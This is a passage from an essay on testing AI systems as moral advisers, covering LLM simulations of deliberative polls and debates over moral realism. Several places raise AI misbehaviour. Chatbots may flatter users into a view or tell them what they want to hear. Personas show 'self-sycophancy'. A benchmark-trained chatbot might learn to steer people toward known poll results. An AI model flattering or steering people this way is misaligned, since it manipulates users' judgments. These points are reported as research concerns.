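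Wali and Tayyab also let the personas see each other's responses. GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, which is closer to the human result but still in the wrong direction. Gemini exaggerated the human change even more, at 18 times its size instead of 6.5.

Jang and colleagues created 498 agents to simulate citizens, using the records of people who had answered the first survey for the Shin-Kori poll on South Korea's half-built reactors. They chose records that matched the real panel's mix of opinions, sexes and ages. Each agent received one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not that person's opinion of the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds.

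The table shows the percentage in favor of finishing the reactors at each stage, among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
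| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real South Korean panel voted to finish the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended with a majority for abandoning them. The simulated panels' final figures were off by 10 to 29 percentage points. Guessing an even split would have been off by 9, and the no-change forecast was off by only 2.

Part of the problem is that the agents' starting opinions differed from the panel's. A tester who knew the panel's real starting point could add the simulated change to it instead of using the simulated totals. DeepSeek would then do very well, since its agents moved by +1.9 points and the panel by +2.2. But with six models, one close match could easily be luck. The other five models' changes ranged from +5.9 to −46 points, and each would have given a worse forecast than assuming no change.

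Jang and colleagues also told each agent which side its human counterpart had chosen in the first survey. This moved the final figures to between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were given. Correcting a simulation this way mainly moves it towards the no-change forecast.

The agents did get some things right. When they could also answer "undecided", the undecided share fell during the exercise in every model, as it had in the real panel. Jang and colleagues also made 21 comparisons between groups whose real opinions differed by more than five points, and the six models correctly identified which group was more supportive of the reactors in 17 to 21 of them. The models therefore had relevant knowledge about Korean opinion, but the simulation's totals were still inaccurate.

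As with America in One Room, the real participants had far more time and information than the agents, which had two one-paragraph summaries and spoke three times.

### What makes a simulated person change sides

Simulated people can change their answers for reasons unrelated to deliberation. To test whether the discussion mattered, Jang and colleagues ran the same agents again in what they call a sealed monologue. Each agent spoke as often as before but saw only its own earlier statements. If the agents had been responding to each other's arguments, this change should have made a large difference.

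Discussion between the agents made little difference. In the Shin-Kori simulation, the final figures with and without discussion differed by at most nine points, and neither version reproduced the panel's vote. Jang and colleagues found the same in a larger set of debates about Korean environmental and family policy, where 41–50% of agents changed sides with discussion and 39–44% did so without it. Discussion had some effect on individual groups, but most of the movement happened without it.

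This alone doesn't show that the agents were unlike people. The real panel's balance of opinion hardly moved during its three-day meeting either, and the Queensland jurors whom Goodin and Niemeyer studied changed their views mostly before the formal discussion. Nobody has isolated real panelists for comparison.

Other results are harder to reconcile with how people think. In the policy debates, about half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides, but 1% or fewer did when the prompt included a one-line reminder of the side they had started on. In the other models, the same reminder reduced the share that switched from 40–50% to 1–27%.

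The agents also responded strangely to the source of an argument. Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying where the argument came from. When the label attributed the argument to the agent's own earlier statement, 93% of GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides. With no label, 75% switched, compared with 34% when the label named an expert and 18% when it named another participant. People also care who is speaking, but few would find an anonymous argument more than twice as convincing as the same argument from an expert.

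Even irrelevant text can change the answers. Wali and Tayyab replaced the political briefing with Wikipedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. The personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini then became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the effect that a weekend of deliberation had on real voters. Wali and Tayyab infer that political content makes GPT-5.1's personas more hostile. The result also suggests that almost any text placed before a question may shift a model's answer. If so, the difference between answers given before and after a briefing doesn't measure a change of mind.

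When Jang and colleagues asked their agents the same survey questions again without any discussion, between 5% and 30% of the answers still changed, depending on the model. This happened even though they had used the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible.

Wali and Tayyab attribute their results to what they call self-sycophancy, in which a model conforms to its stereotype of the persona and ignores the briefing. GPT-5.1, for example, might associate Republicans who read about politics with growing dislike of Democrats. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that they can't establish what is happening inside a model from its answers alone. The explanation fits Gemini less well. They say Gemini stereotypes people as favoring their own party, but after the briefing its personas agreed more with criticisms of their own party. Gemini's answers also depended heavily on wording.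 When the questions named the other party instead of saying "those people", its change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34, which is close to the human figure, although this version left out the independents.

### Too little disagreement

Simulated people should also disagree with each other about as much as real people do. In a separate survey by Jang and colleagues, 640 Korean personas answered policy questions before any deliberation. On environmental policy, two GPT-6-sol personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with only 4–8% for two real people matched in the same ways. On abortion, one of the few plainly moral questions in these studies, 97% of GPT-6-sol's American personas took a position that 61% of Americans hold.

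Flechtner ran groups of five models 1,980 times on twelve topics that real citizens' assemblies had considered. In 1,320 runs the models discussed the topic, and in the rest they only took the survey twice. He measured a group's diversity by the average distance between its members' survey answers. Model groups began roughly a third as diverse as human groups, at about 6.5 compared with 18.8. Deliberation reduced the distance by 1.2 in human groups and increased it by 0.3 to 0.4 in model groups.

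The low starting figure isn't surprising, because most of the groups were five copies of one model with no personas. Mixing models from different companies raised diversity only to about 9.5. In a pilot with 60 deliberations, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on clusters of real participants' answers. This raised diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but discussion didn't make the agents' policies fit their considerations better. The Deliberative Reason Index rose by about 0.10 in the human assemblies but didn't change significantly in the persona groups. This suggests that too little diversity wasn't the model groups' only problem, though a pilot on three topics with two models can't settle this.

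Groups without personas scored about 0.03 higher on the index when Flechtner told them to follow the norms of good deliberation. Their scores rose most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on some ethically contested topics, such as what the Swedish city of Uppsala should do about begging. Twelve topics are too few to be sure of this pattern, but it is a bad sign for using simulated deliberation to forecast moral judgments.

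None of these problems is obvious from the discussions. Flechtner's models averaged 2.94 on a scale from 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, and participants in a real Deliberative Poll averaged 2.98. Jang and colleagues found that debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well as the others on nearly every measure of quality. A tester who found the transcripts thoughtful would learn very little about whether the simulated vote was accurate.

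### Moving people as deliberation would

Even if a chatbot can't imitate people, it might affect them the way deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues tested this with DeliberationBench. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for their opinions on proposals from one of twelve topics. Participants then had a text conversation with one of six chatbots and gave their opinions again. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel.

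All 65 proposals came from four American Deliberative Polls, so Hewitt and colleagues could compare the average change on each proposal with the change at the poll. About half concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest taxes, benefits, energy and voting. A few were close to moral questions, such as whether people may use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person.

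The changes after the conversations tended to resemble the changes at the polls. The resemblance was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), though these p-values don't measure how close it was. It didn't appear among people who had talked about travel, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it.

The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell by 0.13 at the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. That rise wasn't clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude only that the conversations didn't reduce disagreement. They also left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican almost unchanged, whereas the polls had narrowed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more than political opponents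 do, though they didn't test this.

DeliberationBench measures how chatbots influence people's opinions. It doesn't test prediction, because the chatbots made no forecasts. A well-written leaflet might change readers' opinions just as a Deliberative Poll would, even though it can't forecast anything, and a pollster might forecast the poll's result perfectly without changing anyone's mind. If the chatbot in Owen's city did well on DeliberationBench, residents would have some reassurance that talking to it wouldn't lead them far from where deliberation would, but they would still have no reason to trust its forecast of 58%.

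Hewitt and colleagues want to use the benchmark to monitor chatbots, but not to train them. A chatbot could flatter someone into the same view that others reach by weighing arguments. It could also tell a user something important that the poll's briefing left out. The user might then move in the opposite direction from the poll's participants, and training would penalize the chatbot for being helpful. The polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration.

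Training on the benchmark would also make people's judgments a worse forecasting target, because a chatbot that had learned to steer people towards known poll results could easily predict the judgments of anyone it had talked to.

### What failed simulations mean for direct forecasts

None of these 2026 studies scored a model's direct forecasts of how likely people were to reach a moral judgment after reflection. Evans and colleagues scored direct forecasts, but these were forecasts of factual judgments after a few minutes' thought, made by algorithms much weaker than current ones. The poor results for simulation are therefore only indirect evidence about the kind of forecast Owen would want.

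They are weak evidence against it, because a forecaster doesn't have to imitate the people it makes forecasts about. An experienced teacher may know that about a third of a class will change their minds after a debate, without being able to guess what any pupil will say. Similarly, a chatbot could start from patterns in past Deliberative Polls, for example that undecided people often divide in much the same way as everyone else. It also wouldn't need a realistic range of characters, because it could estimate 58% directly, while a simulation produces that figure only if the right number of personas say yes.

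As a check, Jang and colleagues asked all six models directly, without a persona, what the Shin-Kori panel had recommended. Every model correctly answered that it had recommended finishing the reactors, although every model's simulated panel had voted the other way. The poll took place in 2017, so the models had presumably learned the result in training rather than forecast it. For the same reason, testers can't fairly score direct forecasts on well-known past polls and need to use polls that haven't happened yet.

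Some of the faults could affect direct forecasts too. If GPT-5.1 has learned that partisans become angrier when they read about politics, it may also predict this when asked directly. Although the six models in the Shin-Kori study came from four companies, they all ended on the same wrong side. If that reflects a shared view of nuclear power, they might also predict that view when asked directly what the public would think on reflection.

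Testers could try to correct predictable errors. Wali and Tayyab suggest running a small Deliberative Poll first and using it to scale down a model's exaggerated changes. Dividing Gemini's −1.36 by 6.5 gives almost exactly the human result, but only because the 6.5 was calculated from that result. The correction would be useful if it also worked on new questions.

Another reason for caution is that most of the models were no longer new by October 2026:

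| Study | Models |
|---|---|
| Wali and Tayyab | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 |
| Flechtner | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 |
| Hewitt and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | The six in the Shin-Kori table above, from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-6-sol |

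The models in the first three rows came out in 2025 or earlier. Jang and colleagues ran six models between August and October 2026, but four were small, fast versions, and all six had step-by-step reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026, but they used it only to grade the quality of the debates.

There is little sign so far that stronger models predict considered judgments better. Of the six models Jang and colleagues used, the oldest, GPT-4.1-mini, came closest to the real panel's final vote. Flechtner also cites a 2025 comparison by Kreia Umbelino and Veri, who tested how well 54 models' survey answers fitted the pattern of people's answers after deliberation. In that comparison, newer models and reasoning models were not consistently better.

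These studies also don't show whether Leike's proposal would work. He wanted to train a model on recordings of real deliberations and on a page or two about each person's life. The 2026 studies used models without that training and mostly described each person with a few demographic facts. A chatbot couldn't work out from Owen's age, job and postcode what his mother was afraid of when she asked for the promise.

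The missing test would be fairly cheap to add to a Deliberative Poll that was going ahead anyway. Before the poll in Owen's city, testers could ask several models to forecast the result of each question directly, have the same models simulate the participants, and seal both sets of results. Afterwards, they could compare the accuracy of both with that of a forecast that nobody would change their mind. If they included Owen's question about breaking a promise, they would also learn whether the models predict moral judgments as well as they predict opinions about taxes.

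## Which tests of moral expertise lose their meaning without moral facts

Suppose a chatbot forecast the results of the care-home poll very accurately. Its developer would probably offer other evidence of the chatbot's moral expertise, for example that rival chatbots give the same advice or that it never contradicts itself. Some of this evidence is useful whether or not there are moral facts, but some of it would mean nothing, or something quite different, without them.

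### Agreement between systems

Suppose three companies build chatbots independently, and all three chatbots tell Owen to move his mother into care. The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, explains why a realist might find this reassuring. If each chatbot is right about yes-or-no moral questions 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

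*0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784*

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single chatbot. With eleven such chatbots, the figure rises to 92%. When all three agree, their answer is right 92.7% of the time, because they are all right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in only 2.7%. But by the same theorem, if each chatbot were right only 40% of the time, the majority would do worse than any single chatbot and be right 35.2% of the time. A realist therefore needs some reason to think that the chatbots do better than chance.

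These figures make sense only if the question has a correct answer. If there is no fact about whether Owen should move his mother, it means nothing to say that each chatbot is right 70% of the time, or that the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Agreement among the three chatbots would show only a shared preference, as when three critics enjoy the same film.

With the forecasting target, the correct answer is instead what Owen would say after his two weeks of reading and visits. If each chatbot predicts this correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority prediction is correct 78.4% of the time. Testers can also measure how accurately each chatbot predicts Owen's answer, which they can't do for accuracy about moral facts.

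On either view, the errors are probably not independent. Flechtner points out that models trained on overlapping text start with more similar views than randomly selected people do. Suppose that in half of all cases the three chatbots repeat the same source, which is right 70% of the time. When all three agree, their answer is right only 76% of the time.

Different models do seem to share opinions. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes a May 2023 survey that gave language models about 1,400 dilemmas. Half were ambiguous, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models were uncertain about these, but a few large commercial models shared clear preferences. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) found that models favor certain moral theories, including act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and suggests that popular training methods may be responsible. Chatbots from rival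 companies might therefore agree because their developers trained them in similar ways. The six models that simulated the Shin-Kori panel, for instance, all got its vote wrong in the same direction.

### Convergence across cultures

Michael Smith expected fully rational people to agree, and Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles. If people who started with very different moral views came to agree after reflection, a realist could say they were responding to the same moral facts, just as astronomers in different countries agree because they are looking at the same sky.

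Michael Huemer thinks history already shows convergence of this kind. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he describes a long shift toward liberal values, meaning treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity, and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Aristotle approved of waging war to capture slaves, and slavery is now illegal in every country. Huemer argues that emotions, culture and genes can't explain why values kept changing in the same direction. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct and that people are gradually discovering this.

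The shift is large, but anti-realists can explain it without moral facts. As people traveled and read more, they learned what life was like for those they had despised, and this could have changed their attitudes. Societies also copied each other, sometimes under pressure. Huemer lists when 49 countries abolished slavery, but because of this copying, the list contains far fewer than 49 independent discoveries.

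Under the forecasting target, it matters less whose reflection counts when people converge. If nearly everyone in Owen's city would reach the same conclusion about locking care-home doors, the council wouldn't have to choose between majority rule and a two-thirds rule. But their agreement wouldn't be evidence of anything else. A chatbot would get credit for predicting it, and would lose credit for predicting agreement on a question people still disagreed about after reflection.

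### Predicting moral change from old texts

Few people in 1700 expected the whole world to outlaw slavery. If a system trained only on texts from before 1700 predicted that it would, it would be natural to trust the system's predictions about which of today's practices our descendants will condemn.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a framework for tests of this kind. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, and for each century they trained language models to stand in for the people of the time. An AI system then moves through history one century at a time and learns from the preferences of each century's stand-in. The researchers measure the system's values on 19 dimensions, using questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews. In a challenge called PG-Predict, the system scores higher the closer its values are to those of later centuries.

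Qiu and colleagues compared methods that simply keep up with each century's preferences with methods that project the trend forward. They tried both with two standard ways of training a model on people's preferences:

| Training technique | Best score from keeping up | Best score from projecting |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 31.7 | 31.3 |

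Projecting the trend helped with one technique, but the highest score came from a method that makes no predictions. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. They also found that the stand-ins reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the texts were in English, and every stand-in began as a version of Llama 3, a modern model whose training data presumably covered the abolition of slavery. Even the thirteenth-century stand-in may therefore contain more information about later morality than it should.

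Even if a system got an excellent score, a realist could treat this as a sign of moral insight only by assuming that later centuries were closer to the moral truth. That assumption is plausible for slavery, but the scoring doesn't depend on it. Qiu and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about the direction of moral progress, so a system would score just as well by correctly predicting that slavery would return.

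The forecasting target has a different problem, since later opinion may not be the result of reflection. Opinion also changes when armies win wars, governments pass laws and children grow up under them. Most Americans in 1900 had never known legal slavery, and probably few of them had weighed the arguments for it. They were also different people from the Americans of 1700, whose considered judgments nobody recorded. An excellent score would show that a system can predict how opinion changes over centuries, but not necessarily what people would endorse on reflection. Testers would learn more about reflection from cases in which the same people changed their minds during a public debate and recorded why.

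### Freedom from evolutionary influence

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) gives realists a reason to distrust human moral judgment. Almost everywhere, people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should treat someone well who has treated them well. Judgments like these helped our ancestors survive and have children. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them. Street concludes that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

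If realism is true, natural selection's influence on our values is either related to the moral facts or unrelated to them. If it is unrelated, most of our moral judgments are probably wrong, because our values came mostly from a force that had nothing to do with the truth. A realist could reply that natural selection favored ancestors who could grasp the moral facts. Street thinks this is bad science, because the judgments that selection favored would have helped our ancestors reproduce whether or not they were true.

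Realists have answered her. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about moral knowledge.

A realist who was still worried might look for an adviser that evolution hadn't shaped. A chatbot has no ancestors, and no mother of its own to favor when judging whether Owen owes his mother more than he owes a stranger, but it learns from human writing, which is full of the attitudes that Street describes. Even if a developer could remove those attitudes, the chatbot's verdicts wouldn't necessarily be true, because removing a source of error doesn't provide a way to learn the moral facts.

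Under the forecasting target, freedom from evolutionary influence would be a handicap. Owen's attachment to his mother will help determine what he concludes, wherever the attachment came from, so a chatbot that ignored it would forecast badly. Testers could still tell Owen how people may have evolved to favor their relatives and ask whether he stands by his judgment. If he does, an advocate of the forecasting target has no further objection to his judgment, and if he changes his mind, a good forecaster should have predicted the change.

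### Shocking verdicts that people later accept

Physicists are impressed when a theory correctly predicts something surprising. A moral adviser might similarly earn trust by condemning something that everyone accepts, if everyone later came to agree. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, compare an adviser built on realist assumptions to a microscope that reveals moral truths people couldn't see before. They also warn that if its verdict conflicts with norms people already accept, there may be no obvious way to decide which to follow. Later agreement helps a realist decide only if later generations are better judges.

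They compare an adviser built on anti-realist assumptions to a food critic, whose opinions are sophisticated but still a matter of taste. They doubt that anyone has a reason to build such an adviser, since it would probably just confirm what people already believe. Forecasting what people would endorse on reflection partly answers this doubt, because a chatbot could then tell people which of their present beliefs wouldn't survive reflection. Suppose 10% of people condemn a practice, and a chatbot correctly predicts that 70% would condemn it after a month's reflection. The prediction would give people information about themselves that they couldn't get from an ordinary opinion poll.

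Whether or not testers believe in moral facts, they have to count the chatbot's judgments that people never come to share as well as those they do. If a chatbot condemned 100 accepted practices, people would probably come to reject a few of them. Testers would also have to rule out that people changed their minds because the chatbot had spent years persuading them.

### Facts and consistency

Some tests work much the same way whether or not there are moral facts. If the chatbot tells Owen that a care home would halve his mother's risk of a serious fall, someone can check the claim against records of falls. A realist and an error theorist have the same reason to check it, since Owen may choose badly by any standard if he is wrong about the risk.

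Getting facts right doesn't show that a chatbot judges promises well. Readers of the research organization Forethought's newsletter have debated a plan to trust AI systems' philosophical conclusions if the systems reason well in checkable subjects. One reader objected that the right way to reason may be different where nobody can check the answers. Chiu et al. found that models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well the models reasoned about moral questions, which gives this objection some support.

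Consistency is also worth testing on either view. Suppose the chatbot says that Owen's promise matters more than his sleep, that his sleep matters more than his sister's convenience, and that her convenience matters more than the promise. These claims can't all be true. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this kind of test to language models. Testers can also check whether answers change when a question is presented differently. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments don't hold up.

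Under the forecasting target, the chatbot's forecasts have to be consistent with each other, but the human judgments it predicts may be inconsistent. Klincewicz and Frank describe an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants prefer a program that will certainly save 200 people to a gamble that might save everyone or no one. When the researchers describe the same program as one under which 400 people will die, participants prefer the gamble, and a good forecaster would predict both answers.

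Klincewicz and Frank think there is little difference between a moral belief and a bias like this one without mind-independent moral facts. But an anti-realist can draw the distinction by showing participants both descriptions side by side. If they give up one of their answers when they notice the programs are the same, that answer was a bias by their own standards.

### Telling moral reasoning from imitation

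A chatbot could be accurate and consistent because its training text contained good answers to the questions. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their road map for evaluating moral competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* explains that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

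Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the road map, explained the proposed tests to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham news site. Evaluators should use cases that models haven't seen before, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They should also vary the details of a case. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, so a competent model should take the party into account and ignore whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

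*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model picks out the same moral features of a case after testers change details that shouldn't matter. Nobody has to decide whether each answer is correct, so the test doesn't rely on a second language model as the judge, which would need the same ability the testers are measuring. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also proposes tests that don't compare models with people, and would apply them before anyone decides which values a model should have. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues hid the morally important features of a case among irrelevant details, and several models did worse than people at finding them.

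Somebody still has to decide which details matter. A realist thinks the moral facts settle this, while an anti-realist can find out what matters to people after reflection. Testers could tell half of a sample that Owen's mother remembers the promise and the other half that she has forgotten it. If the two halves reach different conclusions after reflection, the detail matters to them, and a good chatbot should have predicted the difference. The test therefore keeps its meaning without moral facts, although realists and anti-realists may sometimes disagree about how a model should respond.

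May told UAB Reporter that a system isn't competent if it produces predictions without responding to the relevant reasons. On the forecasting target, by contrast, a chatbot gets full credit for an accurate forecast however it arrived at it. This disagreement may not affect scores much, because a chatbot that could only repeat familiar answers would probably forecast badly on new cases. It matters more to Owen if he wants the chatbot to explain its advice, since the reasons it gives him may have nothing to do with how it reached its forecast.

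May doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence, but Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* holds that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. It suggests that the best way to see this is to ask a very capable model about a moral problem. The answers may well be impressive, but a model that was only good at imitating moral reasoning would also give impressive answers to familiar dilemmas.

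### Lasting endorsement and regret

Some tests, such as calibration, matter more if people's considered judgments are the standard. A chatbot is well calibrated if what it calls 70% likely happens about 70% of the time. To a moral realist, good calibration about Owen's conclusions mainly shows that the chatbot understands people like Owen.

Another test is whether people go on endorsing the judgment that the chatbot predicted. Under the forecasting target, this is the best evidence available. If Owen still endorses his answer after every further stage of reflection, testers have come as close as they can to learning what he would endorse on reflection. For a realist, lasting endorsement is weak evidence of truth, since many slaveholders endorsed slavery all their lives.

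Testers can also ask whether people later regret acting on the advice, but they should ask about the decision and the outcome separately. If Owen's mother catches pneumonia in the care home and dies, he may wish he had kept her with him and still think he decided correctly given what he knew. A lack of regret can also mislead testers, because people tend to accept what they can't undo.

Testers could give the advice to a random half of a group of volunteers. This would work better than comparing people who followed the advice with people who rejected it, because those who rejected it may have been more torn from the start. If 20% of the volunteers who didn't get the advice regretted their decision a year later, compared with 12% of those who got it, the advice probably helped people make decisions they could live with. The result would still leave out Owen's mother, who might regret the move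 every day.

The table summarizes how each test changes:

| Test | A pass shows, if there are moral facts | A pass shows, under the forecasting target | What is left without moral facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between independent systems | The shared verdict is more likely to be true | The shared forecast is more likely to be accurate | Agreement between forecasts |
| Convergence across cultures | People may be discovering the same truth | One forecast fits nearly everyone | Less need to choose whose reflection counts |
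| Predicting past moral change | The system foresees moral progress, if later views were better | The system foresees changes in opinion | Cases in which people changed their minds by reflecting |
| Freedom from evolutionary influence | The system lacks one source of error | Nothing, and its forecasts are probably worse | Whether people keep a judgment after learning where it came from |
| Shocking verdict that people later accept | The system may have made a discovery | The system predicted a large change of mind | A count of hits and misses |
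| Factual accuracy | The advice relies on true information | The same | The whole test |
| Consistency | The system's verdicts could all be true | Its forecasts could all be accurate | The whole test, for the system's own claims |
| Sensitivity to relevant changes | The system responds to what matters | It predicts what matters to people | The whole test, with people's judgments deciding what is relevant |
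| Calibration | The system understands people | Its probabilities are reliable | More weight than before |
| Lasting endorsement | Weak evidence of truth | The judgment is a settled one | More weight than before |
| Absence of regret | Weak evidence that the decision was right | People stand by what they did | More weight than before |

### When a system disagrees with nearly everyone

Suppose the city holds a weekend poll on whether it is permissible to raise pigs for meat, and 90% of participants say yes at the end. A chatbot says that their considered view is mistaken and that raising pigs for meat is seriously wrong. A realist can call this a discovery, since 90% of people may be wrong even after a weekend's thought. Under the forecasting target, the chatbot's claim is an error unless further reflection would lead people to agree with it.

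Testers can score the chatbot only on claims about what people would conclude. If it had forecast a 10% chance that each participant would say yes, and 90% did, its average Brier score would be 0.73, nearly three times as bad as always forecasting 50%. If it had predicted the 90% correctly but also forecast that most people would change their minds after a year that includes visits to farms and slaughterhouses, testers could put some of the participants through that year. But if it claims that raising pigs for meat is wrong whatever anyone would conclude, no reflection procedure can provide evidence for or against that claim.

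Realists can object that this test rules out moral reformers. Someone who condemned slavery in 1700 disagreed with most free people, and might still have disagreed with them after any weekend of discussion they would have agreed to attend. The sample would almost certainly have excluded slaves. A chatbot that predicted considered judgments perfectly might have told slaveholders that they would still support slavery after reflection, and by this test that would have been good advice.

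An anti-realist can reply that a reformer can be right when everyone else is wrong even if there are no stance-independent moral facts. Street describes a view on which someone has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does in reflective equilibrium, so a person, or a whole society, can be mistaken about their own reasons. Reformers show people what they have overlooked or what their own commitments imply. Abolitionists did both when they published accounts of conditions on slave ships and asked Christian readers how they could tolerate them. They were in effect predicting that their readers would condemn the trade if they knew more about it.

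This reply covers only reformers whose views people would eventually endorse on reflection. The realist can still ask about fully informed, perfectly coherent slaveholders who would never change their minds. As with Gibbard's Caligula, an anti-realist can condemn them only by her own values, not by a forecast of theirs. This is a limit of forecasting, but it doesn't show that there are moral facts. Realists have a problem too, because evaluators can't tell a reformer from a crank if no amount of reflection would lead people to endorse her views. Even if a moral fact made her right, evaluators couldn't use it to choose between chatbots.

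The anti-realist's reply is also weaker for real tests than it is in theory, because a weekend poll cuts short the open-ended reflection that reflective equilibrium allows. The campaign against slavery, for example, took generations. Evaluators can partly allow for this by scoring forecasts for a weekend and for a year separately. They can also let the chatbot disagree with the majority without losing points, as long as it correctly forecasts what the majority will think.

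### Testing without settling whether realism is true

Someone who doesn't know whether there are moral facts can still rule out many bad advisers. If the council in Owen's city is choosing a chatbot, it can first test for factual accuracy, consistency and sensitivity to relevant changes, since failing any of these is a serious fault whether or not there are moral facts. It can then compare the chatbots' forecasts of people's considered judgments. These forecasts matter directly if the goal is to predict those judgments, and a realist can treat them as indirect evidence of what is right.

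The council should be more careful with agreement between chatbots. It can use their sealed forecasts to check how often they miss the same questions, and give their agreement little weight if they usually do. Even if their forecasting errors were independent, their moral errors might not be. Historical tests and freedom from evolutionary influence are poor grounds for choosing a chatbot. A realist would need further assumptions to learn anything from them, and if the goal is to predict what people would endorse on reflection, they measure something else.

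If a chatbot condemns something that nearly everyone accepts, the council can put its argument into the next briefing. If people come to agree with it after hearing both sides, realists and anti-realists both have a reason to take the verdict seriously. If they don't, the council has to rely on its own estimates of how likely the chatbot is to be right. Suppose a councilor thinks there is a 50% chance that moral facts exist and, if they do, a 10% chance that the chatbot is right about pigs and nearly everyone else is wrong. She should then put the chance that the chatbot has discovered a moral fact at 5%. That is too low to justify banning pork, but it might justify a small precaution, such as serving less of it in the city's care homes.
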